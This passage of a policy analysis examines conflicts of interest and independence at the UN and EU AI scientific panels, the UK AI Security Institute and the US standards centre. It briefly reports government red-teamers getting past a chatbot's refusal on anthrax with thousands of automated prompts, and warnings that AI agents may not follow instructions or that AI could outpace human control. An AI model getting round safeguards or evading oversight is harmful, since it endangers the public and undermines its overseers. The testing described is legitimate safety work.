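The gaps arose from political disagreement. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the negotiations in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. The bloc wanted governments to give the panel administrative guidance and to have more say in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to protect the panel from big technology companies, but they could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague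 text.

The IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart each have a plenary of member states that decides the rules on conflicts of interest. The AI panel's elected leaders have to write and administer its rules themselves. They can do this without political interference, but they also decide how strictly to treat themselves and their colleagues.

### Choosing the 40 members

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN panel through an open call in autumn 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the applications. Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 40 people to the General Assembly.

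The UN General Assembly approved the members of its scientific panel on AI in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, for terms that run until February 2029. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the US called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. According to the Inquirer, a US representative also complained of "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members and warned that authoritarian governments might influence such bodies. Ukraine supported the panel but saw a possible conflict of interest in an expert nominated by Russia.

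At their first meeting, in March, the members elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

Oweke counted four members with main jobs at big US technology companies. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page identifies them:

- Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya.
- Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind.
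- Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta.
- Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce, a business software company, and a professor at Stanford.

A broader count of members with industry ties would be higher. Andrei Neznamov, the only Russian member, is a managing director at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which builds its own language models. Román Orús co-founded the Spanish company Multiverse Computing and is its chief scientific officer. Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud computing business and now directs a research laboratory in China.

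The nationality rule did little to spread members across employers. Only two members are American, but at least ten work for American universities or companies. Under the rule, an Ethiopian at Microsoft and an Italian at Salesforce count toward geographical balance, although both companies are based in the United States.

Other members are close to governments. Neznamov also chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission, and Yutaka Matsuo chairs the expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. Like the company scientists, they serve in a personal capacity, but a finding that embarrassed their government could be awkward for them.

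The four employees of US companies make up a tenth of the panel, too few to control it. They could have more influence in a small drafting group. The panel's first report covers seven subjects, and an even split of the members would have put fewer than six on each. But nobody on the panel works for OpenAI or Anthropic, so few members have inside knowledge of the newest models.

### The preliminary report

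The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, four months after its first meeting. The panel warns that AI is advancing faster than people's ability to measure or govern it, that a few companies and countries hold most of the power to develop it, and that nobody can guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions.

At the United Nations briefing that launched the report, Ressa said the members had written it in about a month and a half. They met in person once, for three days, and held more than 60 meetings online. The IPCC takes six to seven years to produce an assessment, which allows for extensive outside review but would be too slow to be useful in this field. The AI panel's figures ran through May and already felt old to Ressa.

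The panel had full discretion over the content. Governments did not approve the text, and the UN's stated policy is that it does not review or approve the findings. By contrast, governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. Bengio told reporters that people with experience of such bodies had advised the panel to keep evidence separate from policy, because mixing truth with preferences distorts it.

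Because of that separation, the forty experts who had just studied the subject could describe the lack of independent testing but could not propose a remedy. When a reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release, Bengio replied that recommendations were not the panel's role. The US government had just allowed Anthropic to restore two advanced models that it had forced the company to withdraw.

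The members reached a "broad consensus", and none had to endorse every point. Ressa called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", since the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. This process helps protect the panel from exaggeration, but it can also give influence to a persistent objector. A company scientist or a member close to a government could get a sentence softened without winning a vote. No published record shows whether either did.

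### The dispute over independence

The most detailed criticism came a week after the panel published its preliminary report, in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* by Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), researchers at Umeå University in Sweden. They stress that they have found no evidence of capture, but object that the panel asks for trust without giving outsiders the means to check its independence.

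The first gap is that panel members' shares, grants and consultancies are not public, though their employers are. The resolution requires members to disclose their interests, and the UN cites this as a safeguard of impartiality, but the report contains no individual declarations. Tucker and colleagues want the AI panel to publish its members' declarations, as the European Medicines Agency does, and to set up a committee that can require recusal.

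The second gap is that the report names its donors but gives no amounts or conditions and does not separate cash from help in kind. The donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund created by eBay's founder. The resolution says that *contributions* should be made public, and a list of donors' names barely meets that requirement. Tucker and colleagues would prefer donors to pay into a common pool, so that no government's money is tied to a particular output.

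A UN official said members of the UN panel would not be paid, according to Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public meetings. Their time may be the panel's largest subsidy, and universities and companies bear much of the cost. Unpaid service tends to favour members with wealthy employers, because a technology company can easily release a scientist for the work, while a professor may have to fit it around teaching.

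The third criticism, from Tucker and colleagues, is that the report's claims about what AI can do rest heavily on evidence from developers and on work close to them, even though the report warns that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems. flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a hostile post on a personal blog, gives an example. The report's box on dangerous cyber capabilities supports its claims about Anthropic's Mythos model with two of Anthropic's own pages and an article by Mozilla, which took part in the company's programme for testing the model.

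The criticism is partly fair. Mozilla used Mythos to find weaknesses in its Firefox browser, so it had direct experience that an outside academic would lack, though it depended on Anthropic for access. Tucker and colleagues also object to the estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every few months. The best-known such estimate comes from METR, an independent evaluator, so grouping it with company announcements makes the evidence look weaker than it is.

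The panel had limited choices because its mandate is to synthesise existing research and it cannot test models. Ressa told reporters that developers are the ones who can see how their systems behave in the real world, and that "everyone else gets what they choose to share". This is information capture in the broad sense, and excluding the four company scientists would not reduce it. The panel could at least state who produced the evidence for each important claim and whether anyone had repeated the test.

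Tucker and colleagues also think the report gives too much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and too little to the everyday harms of existing systems. They note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent members. That would be a bias of opinion rather than a financial conflict, and declarations of interests would not reveal it. The emphasis also fits poorly with the suspicion that companies shaped the report, since they are unlikely to have chosen its warnings about concentrated power and uncontrolled agents.

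In September 2026 the panel drew attention for the opposite reason when it warned against "apocalyptic" language about AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Facts Over Fear* (2026). That message may suit developers better, but it can still be correct. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires a consistent tilt towards industry, and two statements that lean in different directions are weak evidence of one.

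Three days later, Ahmed (2026) made a more specific accusation in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reporting that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". Such ties are more remote than a job at an AI company, but they still matter because a donor with money in a developer may gain or lose from what the panel writes about it. The resolution requires disclosure from members and candidates, while donors only have to accept publicity. No new conflict-of-interest rules appear to have followed by early December.

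Such transparency takes little effort. The critics' own article disclosed at the end, in a sentence or two each, that Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel and that *Tech Policy Press*, which published the article, has received grants from the Omidyar Network.

### Influence from governments and the UN

The panel's secretariat is another source of influence. Oweke writes that UN agencies compete for mandates and donor money, and that governments did not want the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat. The head of that office coordinates the secretariat anyway. UN employees can't be panel members, but the report lists nine UN officials as rapporteurs. Tucker and colleagues call for a firewall between the scientific work and the secretariat.

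The staff who helped with editing and drafting answered to the panel on content and to the United Nations University, a research institution, on administrative matters.

Governments have a stronger means of influencing the panel, because the General Assembly may reconsider its terms of reference at a review in the session that begins in September 2027. The next annual report is due in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. Members will therefore be finishing a report about AI companies and the countries that host them while governments prepare for the review.

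### A commission of executives

The ITU took a very different approach with its AI for Good Global Commission, whose co-chairs are Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, and Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda. Common Dreams, a left-leaning news site, reported that the members included Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and a co-founder of Anthropic, as well as Estonia's president and the head of the ITU. The commission planned its first meeting for 8 July 2026 in Geneva, the day after the first Global Dialogue ended.

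Such a commission does not claim to be scientifically independent. Amazon's chief executive has an obvious interest in AI, even without a declaration, and he can make commitments for his company that a staff scientist cannot. But a company head who co-chairs the meetings can also influence what they discuss.

The two bodies may be easy to confuse because the UN convened both and they met governments in the same city in the same week. Salesforce's chief executive sits on the commission, and its chief scientist sits on the panel. The resolution's affiliation rule applies only within the panel, so it doesn't prevent a company from having roles in several UN bodies.

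### The EU panel and its alerts

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 created a scientific panel with a more direct role in regulation than the UN panel has. Its experts advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. They help develop ways to evaluate models, advise on which ones pose "systemic risk", meaning risk large enough to affect the whole EU market, and assist national authorities on request. The Commission named 60 experts in June 2026 to renewable two-year terms.

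The panel's most important power is the "qualified alert", which works as follows:

1. The panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk.
2. It sends the AI Office an alert with the facts and its reasons.
3. The Commission informs the European AI Board, which represents the member states. It may then demand documents from the company or evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. It can appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation.
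4. If the evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission may require the company to reduce the risk, or restrict or withdraw the model.

An alert from the EU panel doesn't oblige the Commission to do anything. This separates advice from decision, but a government that wanted to protect its national AI company could lobby the Commission to ignore an alert. The EU panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company if the panel needs it for its work. The UN panel can't get information this way.

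The EU AI Act's conflict-of-interest rules are stricter than the UN's. Experts must show "independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models". They may not take instructions from anyone and must each publish a declaration of interests. The AI Office must set up procedures to prevent and manage conflicts.

The four employees of US companies on the UN panel could not meet the independence test while they kept their jobs. Neznamov and Orús would fail it too. Some academics could also fail, because a "provider" under the Act is anyone who develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, even free of charge. A professor who runs a small AI start-up could fail even if the start-up had nothing to do with the models the panel examines.

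The Act doesn't specify whether someone who left a developer last month is independent, or how to treat a researcher whose laboratory relies on a company's grant or donated computing power. It also sets no cooling-off period for experts who leave the panel to join a company they have assessed.

### How strict should the EU test be?

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued for strict exclusion in its 2024 letter to the Commission, partly because of the risk of legal challenges. The Hopveus ruling makes that risk serious. If the Commission restricted a model after an alert, and the company found that one of the experts behind the alert was a paid consultant to a rival, the company could ask the court to annul the decision. The Commission might answer that it had evaluated the model itself, but excluding such experts would be safer than relying on that argument.

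Secrecy strengthens the case because an expert who helps evaluate a model may see code and test results that would be very valuable to a competitor. The study of US patent examiners suggests that the temptation to help a past or future employer is also greater when few outsiders can see the work.

The argument for admitting people with recent industry experience is based on how quickly their knowledge goes out of date. If the EU panel copied the EMA's three-year limit, an expert would need to have left their company by December 2023 to be free of restrictions in December 2026. That was before developers released the first models trained to reason at length, and before AI agents could do much useful work. The expert would still understand how companies train models and make decisions, but would have little inside knowledge of the systems that now worry regulators.

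A panel without former employees may still have ties to companies. Academics who study the newest models often need companies' money, computing power or early access, and a rule that covers only employment would miss these ties. Former employees may also recognise what a company has left out of its documents. FAA engineers needed this skill to see that a Boeing system described as routine was new.

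These arguments are compatible if the rules treat current and past ties differently. A current job, consultancy or shareholding gives an expert a stake in almost every decision, because the few frontier AI developers all compete with one another. Recusal would leave the expert with hardly anything to do, so exclusion makes more sense. Someone who has left and sold any shares has no financial reason to favour anyone, though loyalties may remain. That person could be recused from work on the former employer's models and still examine everyone else's.

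Shares may be the hardest conflict of interest to resolve, because researchers at AI companies often receive them as pay and can't easily sell them while the company is private. A more cautious option would be IARC's "invited specialist" role, which lets someone join the discussion but not the final evaluation.

Public declarations of interest help whichever rule the Commission adopts. They let journalists and rival companies spot an undeclared tie while the panel can still replace the expert, rather than after a decision has reached court.

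### The two panels on the five questions

| Question | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the expertise? | 40 members, mostly academics, including four employees of large US technology companies | 60 experts who must be independent of AI providers |
| Who pays? | Three governments, a private fund and the UN; members' employers bear much of the cost of their time | The EU, with possible fees from member states that use the experts |
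| Who decides? | The panel decides what its report says; governments decide policy | The panel decides whether to issue an alert; the Commission decides whether to act |
| Which interest rules apply? | Disclosure and a limit of two members per affiliation; no published declarations in the first report | An independence test, published declarations and conflict procedures |
| What do the results show? | One preliminary report, with no clear tilt towards industry but heavy reliance on its evidence | Too new to judge |

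The EU panel's rules are stricter partly because its work can affect companies more directly. An EU alert can start proceedings against one company, often on the basis of confidential information. A biased UN report may mislead governments, but it can't remove a product from the market, and other scientists can dispute it in public. The UN panel could still publish its members' declarations of interest without excluding anyone, and it has more reason to do so than the EU panel because it admits people who currently work for companies.

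Stricter conflict-of-interest rules do not give either panel better information. The EU panel can ask the Commission to obtain a company's documents or have a model tested, although the AI Office needs staff who can do the testing. The UN panel has to rely on what developers, universities and governments publish.

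## The UK and US AI institutes: governments hire from the laboratories

The UK and US governments already employ people who can test advanced AI models themselves, the kind of staff the EU's AI Office needs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff, and several of its leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The US equivalent, a centre within the Commerce Department, has about an eighth of AISI's funding and lost two directors between April and July 2026. An international body would probably recruit from both or rely on their results.

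### How Britain built its testing team

The institute grew out of a meeting in 2023 between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalls in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a 2026 New York Times profile in The Star, that the pace of progress was "surprising even to them". His government set up a taskforce that year under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. In November, at an international AI summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced a permanent institute. The companies therefore helped persuade the government that it needed the body that now tests them. But Sunak told the New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

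The AI Security Institute says it is designed "like a startup in the government". Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer until September 2026, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Other staff came from universities, start-ups and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, sits on the advisory board. Kwak recommended this kind of varied recruitment.

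The institute receives £66 million a year and has priority access to public supercomputers. Staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000), far more than most civil service specialists. If 100 researchers all earned the maximum, their salaries would take up less than a quarter of the budget. But AI companies pay much more, and matching offers of $2 million a year for all 100 would cost more than twice the budget.

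So the institute depends on people who will accept a large pay cut for a temporary stint in government, which some call a "tour of duty". Xander Davies, 25, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, took the job instead of one in San Francisco. The low pay probably deters people who mainly want money, though many recruits may later return to the industry.

Some evidence suggests that these recruits do not go easy on the industry. The New York Times profile describes a chatbot that refused to help with making anthrax until testers sent it thousands of automated prompts. Davies's team also got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The testers then reported their findings to the company so that it could fix the problem. According to the profile, the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. This record is encouraging but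 incomplete, because the institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

### Shares and next jobs

Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic, and he sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest after he joined the government. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by mid-2026 it seemed likely to reach $900 billion. New investors would have diluted his holding, so its value would have grown less than 225-fold, but he clearly gave up a great deal. He called the decision "expensive" and said it was the right one.

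Other staff have to follow the general civil service rules, because the institute is part of a government department. They must declare relevant interests and may need approval for certain jobs after they leave. There does not appear to be a public register of the researchers' interests like the one the European Medicines Agency keeps for its experts, so outsiders can't check whether testers still hold shares in the companies whose models they are testing.

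The government does not appear to publish figures on where researchers go next either. One senior move is public. Leung gave up her full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became the institute's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Her move is little evidence of what other staff do, and without better data nobody can test whether researchers favour future employers, as some US patent examiners did.

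### Access that others can withdraw

The institute has no regulatory power. Companies voluntarily let it test their models, but its researchers do not learn how the companies trained the models. In the spring of 2026 this arrangement seemed to work well. Anthropic had decided not to release its Mythos model to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced Mythos.

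In September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for a limited group of approved partners without giving the institute access. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, says this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Similar organisations in the United States did get access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes British fears that only Washington would review frontier models in future. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the government replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier.

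Anthropic at first seemed to have chosen to avoid testing by the British institute, but it is hard to tell how much of the decision was its own. About two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US officials had tested them. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) quotes a senior official whose explanation began "Because they're American companies". The official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic had said at the launch that it was working with the US government to widen access. The reports do not establish whether the White House made its request before Anthropic left the institute out.

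The institute got its access back in October, after the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for it. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan was "very confident" about testing the latest models, but added that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The institute lost its access despite its skilled staff and large budget. That access depended on the companies' goodwill and on the government of the country where they are based, and ministers had to step in to restore it. The IAEA has a similar problem when a country refuses its inspectors, but it can at least point to an agreement that the country signed.

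### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026 the institute's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day and promised to publish it that afternoon. The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and there was evidence that this was speeding up development. They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they also found "significant limitations" in current safety techniques and saw no reliable evidence that these would be adequate for much more capable systems.

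The letter is some evidence of independence, since a captured institute would be unlikely to tell the head of government that the industry's safety methods might fail. But some of the industry's leaders agreed with it, which makes the evidence weaker. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham told the MPs that people in the laboratories had said intervention was needed. His office said he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date. The warning also suited Burnham's plans, since he had already promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Independence would be easier to judge if the institute published a finding that both the government and a major developer wanted to keep quiet.

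Parliament has struggled to get information from both the institute and the companies. In July 2026 the Commons business committee asked to meet the institute. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026) that the institute took almost two months to respond with a date, and that MPs would be away then. On 4 December Anthropic refused to give the committee the full version of a report on its research by METR, an independent evaluator. Writing for the company in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) said the missing passages could help other developers move faster, but accepted that leaving them out made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne asked for a confidential copy the same day. MPs who can't see the evidence have to rely on the government's own experts, which makes it more important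 that those experts answer to Parliament.

### Matt Clifford's two jobs

The best-documented British conflict of interest of 2026 arose outside the institute and involved Matt Clifford, who had advised the prime minister on AI and written the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. He was also the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk research. Much of the research ARIA funds involves AI, though it does not regulate AI companies.

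The main dates come from McDonald (2026), a letter in which the science minister, Chris McDonald, answered questions from the Commons science committee:

- **31 July:** Officials learned that Clifford intended to work for Anthropic.
- **August:** His department agreed on measures that would let him do both jobs.
- **2 September:** The public learned of his new job.
- **4 September:** The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote to the government about a "clear conflict of interest".
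- **6 September:** Clifford decided to resign from ARIA.
- **18 September:** McDonald told the committee that Clifford would stay until 6 November, to allow an orderly handover.

Clifford became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, responsible for relations with governments outside North America. Under the August measures, he had to stand aside from ARIA decisions that could benefit Anthropic and could not use what he learned at ARIA to help the company. The department's most senior official approved the measures after an assessment under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies.

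Although the government followed a procedure, the arrangement collapsed within days of becoming public. Clifford said he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work, while The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, observes that the facts fit both accounts.

The rules for his last two months were stricter than the August ones appear to have been, although the August measures were supposed to let him stay on as chair. He had to avoid any decision that could influence the wider AI sector in a way that disproportionately benefited Anthropic. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic while he remained, and had to report to the department every fortnight on its use of the safeguards. He also had to consider whether Anthropic's public positions might conflict with his duties as chair.

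These rules protected ARIA from favouritism, but they also stopped it from working with a leading AI company while that company employed its chair. The same arrangement would be a greater hindrance to a public body that depends more heavily on AI companies.

Onwurah's most useful question, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), was whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to solve. In reply, McDonald listed the safeguards and promised a review of how the department handles conflicts, but did not identify one too serious for recusal. After Clifford resigned, Onwurah still thought "questions remain", according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

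The European Medicines Agency settles such cases in advance with a same-day rule for experts who return to industry. Under that rule, Clifford would have left ARIA by 31 July, more than three months before he did, and officials would not have needed to negotiate safeguards.

There is a reasonable case for the department's original decision. Part-time chairs of research agencies often have other jobs, and people with business experience can be good at choosing risky projects. No public evidence shows that Clifford used his position to help Anthropic. Recusal can also work well when a conflict affects only a few decisions, but it was a poor fit here because so much of ARIA's work involved AI.

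Recusal also did nothing about Clifford's knowledge or contacts. In *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI Strategy*, a critical opinion piece, Darling (2026) objects that British start-ups would have to compete with the country's best-connected AI lobbyist, who was supposed to champion them against American companies. His contacts would have been just as valuable to Anthropic if he had resigned from ARIA before joining. A cooling-off period would have delayed their use, though it might also have discouraged someone with his experience from advising the government at all.

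### The American centre and its directors

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops technical standards. The institute tested models under voluntary agreements with companies. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

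The centre gets $10 million a year. At the top British salary of about $195,000, that would pay for 51 researchers and leave nothing for computers, offices or other staff. This is too little for a country with most of the leading developers, and it makes it harder for the centre's staff to check companies' claims themselves.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns to lead the centre. He had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so he had the same sort of industry experience that Irving and Leung brought to the British institute. According to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), he started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. The newspaper's anonymous sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, which had fought bitterly with the administration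 in the preceding months.

The Commerce Department gave a milder account. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department chose someone else. A department official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in another direction. The two accounts differ on whether he had begun the job and who made the decision, but in both accounts the government chose him and then changed its mind.

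An ordinary conflict-of-interest rule might also have caused difficulties for Burns. The head of a testing centre can hardly stand aside whenever Anthropic's models come up, because Anthropic is one of the few companies that matter most. A careful government might have required him to sell any shares and leave decisions about Anthropic to a deputy, or decided not to appoint him.

But the department knew where he had worked when it selected him, and nobody has reported that it found a new financial interest during those four days. He had also worked at OpenAI, and the reports mention no objection to that. If the Post's sources are right, the officials were concerned about a company that the administration was fighting, and they gave less weight to his knowledge of the industry.

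His replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, resigned in July after about three months. Collins (2026), in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, found no public explanation. The director of NIST, Arvind Raman, became acting head of the centre as well (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), and the centre still had no permanent leader in November.

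### Two readings of the White House's role

The centre also stopped publishing its research, including reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. In November, two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current employees, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The Associated Press article, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), gives two interpretations of the arrangement.

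Critics fear that the White House could politicise judgements about dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, or soften findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, said she hoped "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" would make these decisions. An informal reporting line increases these risks because nobody outside government can see what the White House asked for or what the staff changed.

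Other people think the arrangement could help the centre, because a small office deep inside a large department is easy to ignore, and closer contact with the president's staff could bring it attention and money. OpenAI had already called for more funding and support for the centre. This is some evidence that companies don't always want weak examiners, though OpenAI may not have wanted strict testing, since a single friendly federal tester might suit it better than several stricter authorities.

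The British case shows that a testing body can be close to the head of government without being silenced. Until September 2026 Leung was both the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, and the institute counts the backing of the prime minister's office among its strengths. The important differences from the US case are that her two roles were public and that the institute continued to publish. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the US centre.

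The evidence so far fits the critics' reading better, but it is not conclusive. The centre had stopped publishing before the public knew about the new arrangement, so the arrangement may not be the cause. Some secrecy is also reasonable, because a detailed report on a model's hacking ability could help criminals. If the centre gets a permanent director and a larger budget, and resumes publishing results that embarrass companies, the optimistic reading will look much stronger.

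### When a company tie becomes a political weapon

Past jobs at AI companies helped the British institute and were reportedly used against Burns in Washington. The two cases are hard to compare, though, because the British government has had no feud with an AI company as bitter as the Trump administration's with Anthropic. Nobody knows whether it would have protected a senior official who came from a company it was fighting. Britain also spends much more on its institute, which would make it stronger even if politicians in both countries behaved the same way.

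Still, the Burns case shows that officials may need protection from a government that dislikes their former employer. Most conflict-of-interest rules are designed to stop companies from influencing officials and rarely provide this protection. It would matter more in an international body, where member states have rival AI industries. An American government might object to anyone who had worked for Alibaba, and a Chinese government to anyone from OpenAI. Either could present its objection as concern about independence.

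Refusing to hire anyone with a company background would prevent governments from using industry ties against officials, but it would also exclude the knowledge that made the British institute useful. A written rule that covers every company equally would sacrifice less of that knowledge. If the rule set out in advance which ties disqualify a candidate and how long they count, a government that wanted to remove someone like Burns would have to show which part of it that person had broken.

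## Proposals for staffing an international AI oversight body

A written rule on company ties would settle who may work for an international AI body, but AI companies also influence policy in ways that no staffing rule can prevent. Wei and colleagues interviewed experts from universities, government and civil society about US policy and list 15 such ways. Agenda-setting, which means steering what officials discuss and how they measure it, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy such as lobbying came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10 and control of information in nine. Officials' respect for high-status people in the industry and influence over the media came up in seven each. The list also includes the revolving door, but it is not among the six mentioned most often.

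Companies can do all of this without any former employees inside a regulator. If an oversight body tests models with measures that developers invented, the developers have influenced the results, regardless of who runs the tests. However, the interviews show how many experts noticed a practice but don't measure how often it changed a rule, and none of the 17 experts spoke for the industry.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and searched for them in 100 news articles about four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances. The most common were narratives, such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and what they call "elusion of law", meaning violations and disputed readings of antitrust, privacy,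 copyright and labour law.

The study is more useful as a catalogue of tactics than as a measure of their success, because its total of 249 is hard to interpret. Journalists tend to write about lobbying when it is controversial, several articles can describe the same episode, and a count of capture patterns leaves out the times when companies lobbied and lost. An executive who complains about red tape is also engaged in advocacy, which by Carpenter and Moss's definition becomes capture only if policy then shifts away from the public interest because of the industry's efforts.

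The European committee JTC 21 writes the technical standards that companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. National standards bodies cast the formal votes, so companies do not have a majority of those votes. But as with the ICH's guidelines, the people who draft a technical text have a lot of influence over it before anyone votes.

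### A standards body that the industry pays for

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body to test frontier models before release. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit funded by its members' fees and supervised by the SEC.

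Under Demis Hassabis's proposal for a US-led global AI watchdog, developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Hassabis hoped the body would be running before the end of the year. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* reports that it could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous. Supporters include Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (Fortune, 2026). Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, two former US government AI officials and a Council on Foreign Relations fellow.

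The developers would pay for this body, and SiliconANGLE reports that a board of "independent leading technical experts and open-source representatives" would lead its work. Hassabis also wants the private sector to provide most of the computing infrastructure and technical talent. The effect on the body's independence depends on whether it hires people or borrows them from companies. The board can appoint and dismiss people the body hires, but a company that lends staff still decides on their promotions and can call them back.

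The plan has advantages. Testing a frontier model takes a lot of expensive hardware, and a levy on developers could pay for both the hardware and higher salaries than most governments offer. FINRA's members and the registries that fund ICANN also can't take their fees to a more lenient regulator.

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can discipline one without putting its own future at risk. An AI body might have only five or six members. If one of them paid a fifth of the budget and took part voluntarily, the body would find it hard to ignore a threat to leave. A government could reduce this danger by making membership compulsory and fixing the fees in advance.

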